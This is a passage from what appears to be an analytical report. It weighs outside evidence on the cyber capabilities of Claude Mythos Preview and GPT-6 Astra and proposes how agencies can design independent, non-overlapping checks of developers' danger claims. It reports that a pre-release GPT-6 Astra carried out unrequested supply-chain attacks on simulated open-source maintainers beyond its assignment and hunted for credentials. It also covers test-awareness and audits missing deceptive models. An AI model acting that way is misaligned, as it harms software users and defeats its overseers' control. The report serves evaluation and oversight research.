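Carlini and colleagues also claimed that the model helps non-experts. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it for an attack in the evening and found a complete one the next morning. This claim about uplift had no comparison group.

Outsiders could check few of the individual discoveries at first, because software maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws and publishing the rest would have helped attackers. Instead, Anthropic published hashes, which are digital fingerprints of its documents, and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. A matching hash will prove that Anthropic already had the document in April, but not that the flaw is serious.

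### Two versions under one name

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first government test of the model. The model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, set at an industrial site.

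OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Anyone comparing the two results could reasonably ask why Anthropic was restricting its model.

In May, UK AISI disclosed that its first test had used an older checkpoint. A newer one finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Epoch AI calls these the "early" and "April" versions, and says Anthropic's partners received the April version. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, so people who said the two models were level were right about that version, but it wasn't the one Anthropic had released to its partners.

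The two range results alone are weak evidence that the versions differ. If both versions had the same completion rate, a little under half, ten attempts each would still produce a gap of three or more completions about a quarter of the time. The completions of Cooling Tower and the other benchmarks that Epoch AI collected make a real difference more likely.

METR's time-horizon estimate for Mythos Preview also came from an early version, so two organisations using separate tasks may have understated the released model's capabilities for the same reason. Neither necessarily made a mistake, but readers needed to know which checkpoint each had tested, and UK AISI's first report gave only the model's name.

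Both of UK AISI's ranges were easier to attack than a real company's network. The model started with access to the network, and it faced no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. After the first test, UK AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended networks without help, but UK AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model later finished both ranges, which strengthened the conclusion about weakly defended networks but left the question about well-defended ones unresolved.

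### Where the checks mostly agree: exploit development

The best evidence on exploit development comes from two benchmarks that appeared after the launch. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on both. ExploitBench, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, automatically checks how far a model gets in attacking Chrome's V8 engine. Mythos Preview gained full control of V8 on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so on any flaw in the same software, although one succeeded on two flaws with proprietary software.

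Mythos Preview built working attacks for 157 of ExploitGym's 898 flaws within two hours, and Opus 4.6 built them for 15. Including attacks that used a different flaw from the intended one raises the totals to 226 and 36. The newer model succeeded roughly six to ten times as often, depending on the counting rule, although these tests ran with some standard defences switched off.

These flaws were already public, so a model might have remembered old attacks on them. Seunghyun Lee, one of ExploitBench's makers, gave evidence against this for at least one case. He and another expert had once discussed the plan that Mythos Preview used and dismissed it as too complex, and he knew of no public information about it.

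Outsiders led the work on these tasks, but Anthropic ran the Claude models on both benchmarks. The makers of ExploitBench then checked the results, which would expose a misreported score or obvious cheating. They would be less likely to notice if Anthropic had elicited more from its newest model than from Opus 4.6. To find that out, someone else would have to run both models.

The same dependence affects Epoch AI's index, which combines about fifteen benchmarks. Epoch estimated that the April version was 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead (1 to 5). Much of the jump came from four sources: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, UK AISI's ranges and SCONE-bench, a set of attacks on programs that hold cryptocurrency. Anthropic co-developed SCONE-bench and ran the Claude models on three of the four. The index is a good summary of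 the evidence, but treating it as another check alongside its components would count the same results twice.

Some of Anthropic's commercial critics accept this part of the claim. Semgrep's *Mythos* calls exploit generation the model's biggest jump, and two other security firms, AISLE and Vidoc Security, say that any real gap with older models is probably in exploit generation. Their agreement is more credible than a partner's praise because they compete with Anthropic, but none of the three had measured how well Mythos Preview builds attacks, so they were mostly judging Anthropic's account.

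The security firm XBOW seems to have found the opposite. Anthropic invited XBOW to test the model before launch, and ten XBOW experts took part. Ziegler (2026) describes the model in *Mythos for Offensive Security* as extremely powerful at auditing source code and good, but less powerful, at validating exploits. The disagreement is partly about words. XBOW tests live websites, and by validation it means proving that an attacker could use a suspected flaw on a particular site. The university benchmarks instead measure how well a model can build complex attacks on browsers and operating systems from a known flaw.

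XBOW's main benchmark can't show whether Mythos Preview improved more at finding flaws or at proving that they work, because a model must do both within 80 actions to pass. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when both models had the website's source code. Ziegler presents this as evidence about discovery, while Epoch AI includes it in an index that mostly measures exploit development. A reader who accepted both would count one result as support for two parts of Anthropic's claim.

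Ziegler doesn't say which checkpoint XBOW had. Anthropic invited XBOW several weeks before the launch, so XBOW may have had the early checkpoint. If so, its finding that the lead over GPT-5.5 was smaller may understate the released model's advantage.

### Where they disagree: discovery

AISLE sells software that searches code for flaws with a range of AI models. In April, its founder and chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, questioned in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* whether finding the flaws that Anthropic had showcased required a restricted model. He cut out the functions containing two of those flaws and asked eight small, cheap models to assess the code. All eight recognised a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, but only one worked out the whole of the OpenBSD flaw.

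Giving a model the faulty function spares it most of the search. A model that always reports a flaw would also have passed the FreeBSD test. After a reader raised this problem, Fort gave models the FreeBSD function before and after its repair. Six models have complete results, with three runs on each version. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code and in 12 of 18 on the repaired code, so a report was only 1.5 times as likely when the flaw was there (a likelihood ratio of 1.5). For three of the six the ratio was exactly 1, so their reports were no evidence of a flaw. One model, GPT-OSS-120b, was right every time.

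Fort acknowledges that his prompts often contained hints, that his results are an upper bound on what the models could find in a full search, and that he didn't test whether the models could build attacks. He argues that a good search system would narrow down the code in the same way before asking a model about it.

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, objected that AISLE had given the answer away. For *Needles and haystacks* (2026), it ran five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, eight times each on the same two flaws. Given the whole file, none produced a completely correct finding. Given only the faulty function, they did much better but still rarely got the OpenBSD flaw completely right.

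The OpenBSD flaw combines three mistakes, one of which involves numbers that wrap round when they get too large. One of AISLE's hints was to consider wraparound. In Semgrep's test, models without a hint noticed that mistake in only 4 of 40 runs, even when shown the right function, so AISLE's hint may have mattered a lot.

But Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* found that Opus 4.6 could identify both flaws without being told which function to examine. Vidoc, which also sells a security product, had the model divide each file into parts and then sent a separate agent to inspect each part. The results for Opus 4.6 fit together once the set-ups are side by side:

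| What Opus 4.6 received | Tester | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole file | Semgrep | 0 of 8 as its main finding, 7 of 8 after a wrong first answer | 0 of 8 |
| Only the faulty function | Semgrep | 8 of 8, with the cause | 1 of 8 in full, 7 of 8 in part |
| The whole file, which the model divided up itself | Vidoc | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The older model could apparently find the flaws if its attention was focused, and it could do the focusing itself. This is an elicitation effect like the one Glazunov and Brand found with GPT-4 Turbo. It is also the strongest evidence that Anthropic's showcase overstated the gap between the models in finding flaws, since Anthropic's own method directed each agent to one file. The costs may have been similar. Vidoc paid less than $30 per file, and Anthropic paid less than $20,000 for a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an average of less than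 $20 per run.

Vidoc's result has limits too. Vidoc chose files that it knew contained a flaw, and it didn't report the number of false alarms. The FreeBSD flaw was in one of the file's 42 parts, and if the agents on the other 41 had each reported something, a person would have had to sort through the list. GPT-5.4 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all three of Vidoc's runs, and neither model fully reproduced two other flaws from Anthropic's list. Three runs per flaw is also very few.

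None of the three firms ran Mythos Preview in its own set-up, so Semgrep's failures with older models and Vidoc's successes don't show whether Mythos Preview would have done better. A fair comparison would run Mythos Preview and the other models on the same code, with the same budget, and count confirmed flaws and false alarms.

### Curl, and the effect of spending

The curl result is often cited against Anthropic because curl's code is a hard, real target. Mythos Preview reported five problems, but only one was a genuine vulnerability, and its severity was low. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, saw no evidence that the model found issues at a more advanced level than earlier AI tools had. In June, Epoch AI took this to suggest that earlier tools had already found nearly everything Mythos Preview could.

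Later findings show that Mythos Preview missed at least some of the flaws in curl. A community effort after the scan led to fixes for 18 more, four of medium severity and 14 low, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. Stenberg then announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the October release would fix another 22, one of them rather significant. Some of these flaws may be in code written after May, but the 25-year-old one in SecurityWeek's headline was already there when the model examined curl.

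This is good evidence that a clean scan by Mythos Preview doesn't prove software is safe. It is weaker evidence that the model is no better than its predecessors, because the later searches involved more people and time than one scan. It also comes from a single project, and other projects had very different experiences. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw.

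Across 21 large organisations, the number of published high- and critical-severity flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May, according to Epoch AI. The rise may not reflect a sudden improvement in discovery, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model to its partners and others securing important software, and a large search with an older model might also have found many more flaws than usual. Epoch AI therefore concludes that it is unclear whether Mythos Preview finds more flaws than older models for the same money, and that its advantage is probably clearer in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

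XBOW's results on cost support the same conclusion. Mythos Preview was more accurate than other models for the same amount of text, but it wasn't the best on XBOW's benchmarks once the firm adjusted for estimated running costs. Sometimes it was better to let a cheaper model try for longer.

There is much less doubt that the model found real flaws. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Anthropic had collected 23,019 candidate flaws from 281 open-source projects by 22 May. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726 (90.8%), but nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119.

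Applying the 90.8% to the rest would add about 19,200 real flaws, but that assumes the reviewed sample was typical. Carlini and colleagues said in April that they sent the most severe candidates to reviewers first, and the model may be more reliable about those. Software can automatically confirm that certain flaws make a program crash, but rating severity takes more judgement. In an early sample of 198 reports, contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89% of the time.

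### The claim, part by part

| Part of Anthropic's claim | Main outside evidence | Verdict | What could bias the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model finds serious unknown flaws | Reviewers confirmed 1,726 flaws | Confirmed that it finds real flaws in large numbers | Anthropic chose which reports to send |
| It finds them much better than older models | XBOW's benchmark supports this; Vidoc and curl cast doubt on it | Open | Spending, different set-ups, vendors' interests |
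| It turns flaws into attacks much better than older models | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, Epoch AI's index | Well supported | Anthropic ran its own models |
| It can attack a network without human help | UK AISI's two ranges | Supported for small, undefended networks | An older checkpoint in the first test |
| It lets non-experts build attacks | None of these checks | Untested from outside | Anthropic's own account is the only source |

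Most of the public argument came from treating a result in one row as evidence about another. AISLE's test measures whether a model can recognise a flaw, so it provides almost no evidence about building attacks. UK AISI's ranges measure whether a model can chain known techniques across a network, not whether it can find new flaws in OpenBSD. If Mythos Preview were a great advance in developing exploits but a modest one in finding flaws, the published results would look much as they do.

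Commercial interests explain some of the remaining differences in emphasis, since each firm sells roughly what it recommends. AISLE concludes that the system around a model matters more than the model, and Semgrep concludes that scanning code before asking a model about it works best. Vidoc says companies need infrastructure for checking results, and XBOW says models need access to live sites. All four agree that a model alone isn't enough, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had nothing to sell. Their measurements deserve more trust than their recommendations, particularly where they published prompts or transcripts that others can inspect.

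UK AISI has no product to sell and wrote its own tasks, so its results are the most independent of Anthropic's. But it tested the checkpoint Anthropic chose, and that choice turned out to matter.

Some disagreement remains after this sorting. Nobody outside Anthropic had published a comparison of Mythos Preview and an older model searching new code on equal budgets. These checks also don't include an attack on a well-defended network or a trial with non-experts. Epoch AI still concludes that wide access to such abilities would probably force companies to repair flaws much faster. The exploit results make that forecast reasonable, but it depends on how attackers and defenders respond, which none of the tests measured.

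### UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's claims about GPT-6 Astra need to be sorted in the same way. By 1 September 2026, OpenAI believed the model had met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 28 September, UK AISI reported that a pre-release version had carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks against targets outside its assignment. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the victims will install. Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

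Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes the targets as simulated maintainers of open-source software. UK AISI ran everything in simulation, unlike the July exercise in which agents on its cyber ranges acted against real systems. It also tested Astra with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off, so the figures don't measure what ordinary customers could make the model do.

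The Critical threshold is about what a model can do to hardened systems without human intervention. UK AISI's result is mainly evidence that Astra can act without human help, because Astra planned and finished a multi-step attack that no person had requested. It provides little evidence about hardened targets, and none about how many real systems Astra could break into.

The result is also some evidence about inclination, which the threshold leaves out. But the published rates count completed attacks, so they mix inclination with skill. If both models had started an attack in 35% of runs, for example, Sol would have succeeded in 18% of its attempts and Astra in 83%. Astra would then be more capable than Sol but no more inclined to attack. The share of runs in which each model tried would separate the two explanations.

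OpenAI makes a different claim about inclination, that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol (34 against 73, according to Socket). UK AISI's result appears to contradict this claim, but the two tests put the models in different situations. OpenAI's tasks were ordinary programming work, where serious flags occurred in roughly one task in a thousand or fewer, while UK AISI was running a security evaluation.

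Both results could therefore be accurate, with Astra better behaved in everyday programming and more dangerous in hacking exercises. Socket cautions that good behaviour in the tested settings doesn't show that the model will respect its limits everywhere. Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol, though it had fewer flags overall. OpenAI itself says the model's awareness of being tested limits what its results show. For a company that wants to use Astra for security work, UK AISI's test is more relevant.

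Evidence on the ability itself has to come from other tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a sharp increase in hacking ability, based partly on FrontierCyber, a set of tasks in which the model attacks current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Those targets are much closer to the wording of the Critical threshold than simulated maintainers. Irregular also used CyScenarioBench, which OpenAI had already relied on for earlier models, so that part of its report is less independent. To interpret the FrontierCyber result, a reader would need to know how many kinds of product Astra broke into and how much help the testers gave it.

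## Design a set of checks that do not fail together

Nobody planned the outside checks on Claude Mythos Preview as a set, and the checks left gaps. A government, funder or developer can avoid such gaps by planning several checks together.

Suppose a developer announces that its new model can break into the network of an ordinary small company and copy customer data without human help. Its evidence is its own benchmark, in which the model succeeded on 30 of 50 simulated networks. A government agency has $900,000 to check the claim, and is choosing between two plans:

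- **Plan A:** three testers each rerun the developer's benchmark, at $300,000 each.
- **Plan B:** one tester reruns the benchmark for $300,000, a security firm builds and runs new tasks for $350,000, and another team runs a field study for $250,000. In the field study, ten small companies let the team copy their networks, including the defences, and the model attacks the copies.

The claim and the prices are fictional.

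### List what the checks share

The agency starts with a grid that records where each check gets everything it depends on.

| | Developer's test | Each rerun (plans A and B) | New tasks (plan B) | Field study (plan B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 simulated networks | Developer's | Security firm's, modelled on recent break-ins | Copies of ten real networks |
| Environment | Developer's | Developer's software on the tester's machines | Security firm's | Field team's |
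| Checkpoint | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | Developer's choice |
| Elicitation | Developer's prompts and tools | Developer's | Security firm's | Security firm's |
| Threat model | Attacker already inside, no defenders | Developer's | Attacker starts outside, no defenders | Attacker starts outside, real defences |
| Graders | Developer's script | Developer's | AI models | Company staff check what the model copied |
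| Funder | Developer | Agency | Agency | Agency |

The reruns differ from the developer's test only in their funder and machines, so under plan A the agency would pay three times for nearly the same evidence. Plan B has weak points too. Every check uses the checkpoint the developer chose. The field team borrows the security firm's prompts to save money, so poor prompts would lower both results.

The threat model is the hardest row to fill in, because testers rarely write their assumptions down. Barnett and Thiergart point out that failure at a proxy task is reassuring only if the harmful act requires success at the proxy. In the developer's benchmark, the model has to work out an administrator's password. A criminal might buy the password instead, so a model that fails at this step could still be dangerous.

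The graders need attention because testers increasingly use AI models to mark answers and read logs. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI models judged about 1,000 items with known answers. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth is roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

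where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. By the same formula, three such judges are worth about 1.7, and no number of them is worth more than 2.6.

Using models from different companies only partly solves this. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports that two AI agents running on the same model both failed on 36% of their missions, compared with the 15% expected if their failures were independent. Pairs from different vendors still failed together far more often than chance. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the most advanced models are more accurate judges but make more of the same mistakes as one another. Mixing them with less capable models gave more independent evidence than using them alone. Having people regrade a random sample would be safer still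 for the security firm.

### Spend on the largest shared item

The agency should ask how likely each shared entry in the grid is to be wrong and whether that error would reverse the result, because a count of shared entries doesn't show which one matters most. The developer's tasks could easily change whether the model gets into a network, for example if the simulated networks are unusually weak, while a shared funder probably wouldn't.

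The earlier method for shared errors gives a rough comparison of the plans. With the same error rates as before, the probability that the claim is true is 0.77 given the developer's result alone. Suppose that a rerun shares 90% of its errors with the developer's test, and that the new tasks and the field study each share 30% of their errors with all the other checks.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
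| Probability that the claim is true if every check agrees with the developer | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Chance that at least one check disagrees if the developer is wrong | 9% | 69% |
| Chance that at least one check disagrees if the developer is right | 6% | 28% |

Plan A would cost $900,000 and raise the probability from 0.77 to 0.78. The percentages of shared errors are guesses, but plan B still does better if the new tasks and the field study share 60% of their errors with the other checks, because agreement then gives a probability of 0.83.

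Plan B also produces more mixed results, even when the developer is right, but the grid helps the agency interpret them. If the rerun succeeds and the new tasks fail, the cause may be the tasks, the prompts, the threat model or the graders. The agency can then change one item at a time, for example by running the new tasks with the developer's prompts. It should reserve some money for this.

After the tasks, the checkpoint is probably the largest item that plan B leaves shared. The agency can't replace it, because only the developer has the model, but it can check that the checkpoint is the right one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, suggests that auditors use statistical signatures of a model's behaviour to confirm that the version they tested is the one in use. This check costs much less than a new set of tasks.

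One rerun is still worth funding because it can catch reporting and coding errors. The Frontier Model Forum suggests concentrating reruns on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Rerunning only those would free money for other checks. Commissioners may have to insist to get even one rerun. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores OpenAI 25% on this point because the company's framework promises to work with outside testers only in some cases and doesn't explicitly commit to having its tests replicated.

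### Add controls and planted faults

Each team should also test one model known to lack the ability and one known to have it. The first can be an old model that has failed on similar networks. If it breaks in, the tasks are too easy or the answers have leaked. The second could be a model that has already completed comparable networks in a government test. If it fails, the prompts may be poor or the target may be unreachable, as it sometimes was for Claude in Irregular's environment.

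The models should have neutral labels so that testers don't know which are controls, although an experienced tester may recognise a model from its style. The team also needs to adapt its prompts to each control as carefully as it does for the new model.

The agency can use controls to check the tasks and plant faults to check the testers. OpenAI's advice to outside evaluators lists ways scores can mislead, and the agency can deliberately create several of them. It can leave an answer file where the model will find it, delete a file that a task needs, write a scoring rule that gives credit for crashing the server, or give the testers a version of the model that refuses some requests. Testers who read their logs should notice these faults. Under plan A, three teams following the same instructions could easily all miss the same answer file.

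The agency can also use the results to estimate the shared part. Suppose it plants 20 faults, and two teams each miss six of them. If their misses were independent, they would miss 1.8 of the same faults on average. If they miss five of the same faults, the beta-factor formula gives a shared part of about 0.8. This estimate reflects how often the teams miss the same faults, which may differ from how often they misjudge the same model.

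Testers should know that some faults will be planted, but not where. Someone who isn't running any of the tests should keep a list of the faults and remove the affected results before scoring, since a forgotten fault would corrupt the check it was meant to improve. The agency should never plant a fault that could hurt outsiders, such as an open internet connection.

### Settle in advance what would change minds

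The developer and the testers should each write down, before testing, which results would change their minds. The agency first asks the developer to make the claim more precise. Suppose they agree that it means the model can get into at least half of small companies' networks. For the field study, they might then agree on this rule:

| Networks entered, out of ten | Agreed interpretation | Chance if the true rate is 50% | Chance if the true rate is 10% |
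|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | Supports the claim | 83% | 1% |
| 2 or 3 | Settles nothing | 16% | 25% |
| 0 or 1 | Counts against the claim | 1% | 74% |

The developer promises that after a result of 0 or 1 it will withdraw the claim about small companies and claim only that the model can break into simulated networks. The security firm, if it is sceptical, promises to accept a result of 4 or more. The rule is much less useful if the true rate is around 30%, because each of the three outcomes is then fairly likely. Testing more companies, at $25,000 each, would narrow the range of rates where this happens.

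If outside testers fail to confirm a developer's danger claim, the developer can always blame weak elicitation, so it should have to raise any objections to the test set-up before it sees the results. The testers should record those objections but decide for themselves whether to change anything, so that the developer doesn't end up designing the check.

The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a commitment. Before testing, a fictional developer tells UK AISI and CAISI that it will raise a model's risk rating if at least three of five conditions are met. One condition is that access to the model raises novices' success by at least 30 percentage points. The standard lets a developer change its interpretation later if new facts emerge, as long as it says so.

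Developers haven't yet met this standard. When Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, they found that none stated concrete results that would have overturned its conclusions. All three reports came out before STREAM, so this omission doesn't show that developers reject the practice now.

### Fix publication before testing starts

The contracts should set a publication date for every check, whatever the result, along with the terms on redaction and approval discussed earlier. The AI Evaluator Forum letter also calls for evaluators to accept no payment or other reward that depends on their findings. Checks that break down should be reported too. If the security firm can't get its tasks to run, readers should know that plan B produced two results instead of three.

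A null result should come with a statement of what the check could have missed. If the model gets into none of the ten companies' networks, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26% (the upper 95% limit). Readers who see only "0 out of 10" may take it as proof that small companies are safe.

Testers also need to know whom to tell if they find something urgent. Charnock and colleagues recommend clear routes for escalating concerns in embedded assessments, and the field team needs them too. It may find a flaw that affects thousands of other companies, and the software's makers need to hear about it long before publication.

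### Report the details and the depth

STREAM has 28 criteria, covering the threat model, how testers built and graded the test, elicitation, the model's scores, the human or other baseline, and how the evaluators interpreted the results. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and one point for meeting the fuller version. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion.

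Reports from 2025 fell well short of the criteria. In the examples Reed and colleagues give, the o3 report at least partly met between 8 of 22 and 11 of 20 applicable criteria, depending on the benchmark. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19. But 16 of the 23 criteria they considered were at least partly met by some report, so companies could improve a lot by copying one another.

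Two reports that follow STREAM contain most of what the agency needs for its grid, including the tasks, graders, model version, prompts and threat model. The standard doesn't cover who paid for a test, and it calls for only a brief description of the environment in tests of AI agents, so the agency should request the funder's name and a fuller description separately. STREAM also covers only benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons, although its developers think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. The field study would need additional reporting rules.

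STREAM rates how fully evaluators report a test, so a bad test can score full marks. Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels instead describe how deeply auditors looked and how confident they can be in their conclusions:

| Level | Time | Access | Rough cost | What the auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, and limited internal information | $300,000–600,000 | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice |
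| 2 | At least months | Part of the model's internals, test logs, interviews across teams | $1 million or more | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sustained concealment |
| 3 | Several years | Full access to models and the authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

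Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain. They recommend Level 1 as a minimum for all leading-edge AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered Levels 3 and 4 infeasible but thought Level 4 might be ready by late 2027 if heavy investment began soon. METR's access at Anthropic in late 2026 looks roughly like Level 2, because it excludes the models' architecture.

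The levels describe audits of a whole company, so they only loosely fit a check of one danger claim. They also grade each audit separately, and only Level 4 requires several teams with "no shared dependencies". Level 1 auditors accept most of what the company tells them without verifying it, so two such audits could repeat the same false statement. A commissioner should therefore publish the level of each check alongside the grid.

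All the checks in plans A and B would be at about Level 1, and $900,000 isn't quite enough for one Level 2 audit. If the agency mainly suspects that the developer's benchmark is unrealistic, plan B is the better use of the money. If it suspects that the developer ran ten benchmarks and published the most alarming one, neither plan is likely to reveal this. The agency would then do better to raise at least another $100,000 for a Level 2 audit, whose auditors would see test logs and could detect selective reporting.

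### Costs and objections

A report detailed enough for others to repeat the check may also help criminals. The security firm's tasks would contain working attacks, and the ten companies wouldn't want their weaknesses published. STREAM lets a report leave out sensitive details if an independent body, such as a government institute, has seen them and provides a statement about them. This works reasonably well, but readers then depend on that body's judgement. If the same institute vouches for every check, it belongs in the grid as another shared item.

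Developers may object that several checks would delay a release. The security firm can avoid some of the delay by building its tasks before the model is finished. The field study must wait for a nearly final version, which could add weeks. But a developer that claims its model is dangerous has usually restricted it already, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so the checks mostly affect how soon the developer can lift the restrictions. The case for waiting is strongest when the developer plans to let anyone download the model, because it can't take the model back afterwards.

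The shortage of qualified testers is harder to solve. The Frontier Model Forum said in 2025 that few organisations could do this work rigorously and securely, and Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) raised the question of whether there are enough qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest an accreditation scheme and teams in which a lead auditor hires specialists. But if every lead auditor hires the same specialist, the checks may share that specialist's mistakes, as the 2024 biology studies may have done through Gryphon Scientific. The grid should therefore include subcontractors. Plan B needs only one team expert at eliciting AI models' capabilities, because ordinary penetration testers, who break into networks for clients, could design the tasks and help copy the companies' networks. The EU's code calls for developers of the riskiest models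 to give outside evaluators free access, which would leave more money for staff.

The last objection is that nobody can compare results if every team uses its own test. OpenAI recommends a shared set-up for comparing models and the strongest credible set-up for finding out what one model can do. On OpenAI's own cyber ranges, GPT-5.5 did better with software that condensed its earlier work during long tasks, so a shared set-up without that feature would have made the model look weaker.

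Evaluation results are already hard to compare. *Evaluation Cards* describes a tool that tracks more than 100,000 results on 635 benchmarks, and reports that the sources use incompatible formats and omit information needed to interpret the scores. Using different tests would therefore lose less comparability than it might seem.

The agency can recover some comparability between the teams' results by having each team run a few of the developer's tasks alongside its own. Mistakes in those tasks would affect every team, but the agency would know where to look for them. Having every team test the same two older models as controls also helps, because readers can see how far above or below them the new model scores on each test. METR did something similar when it changed its tasks in 2026 and retested older models on the new set. Two reference models give only a rough scale, and a model that beats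 both by a wide margin may be hard to place on it.
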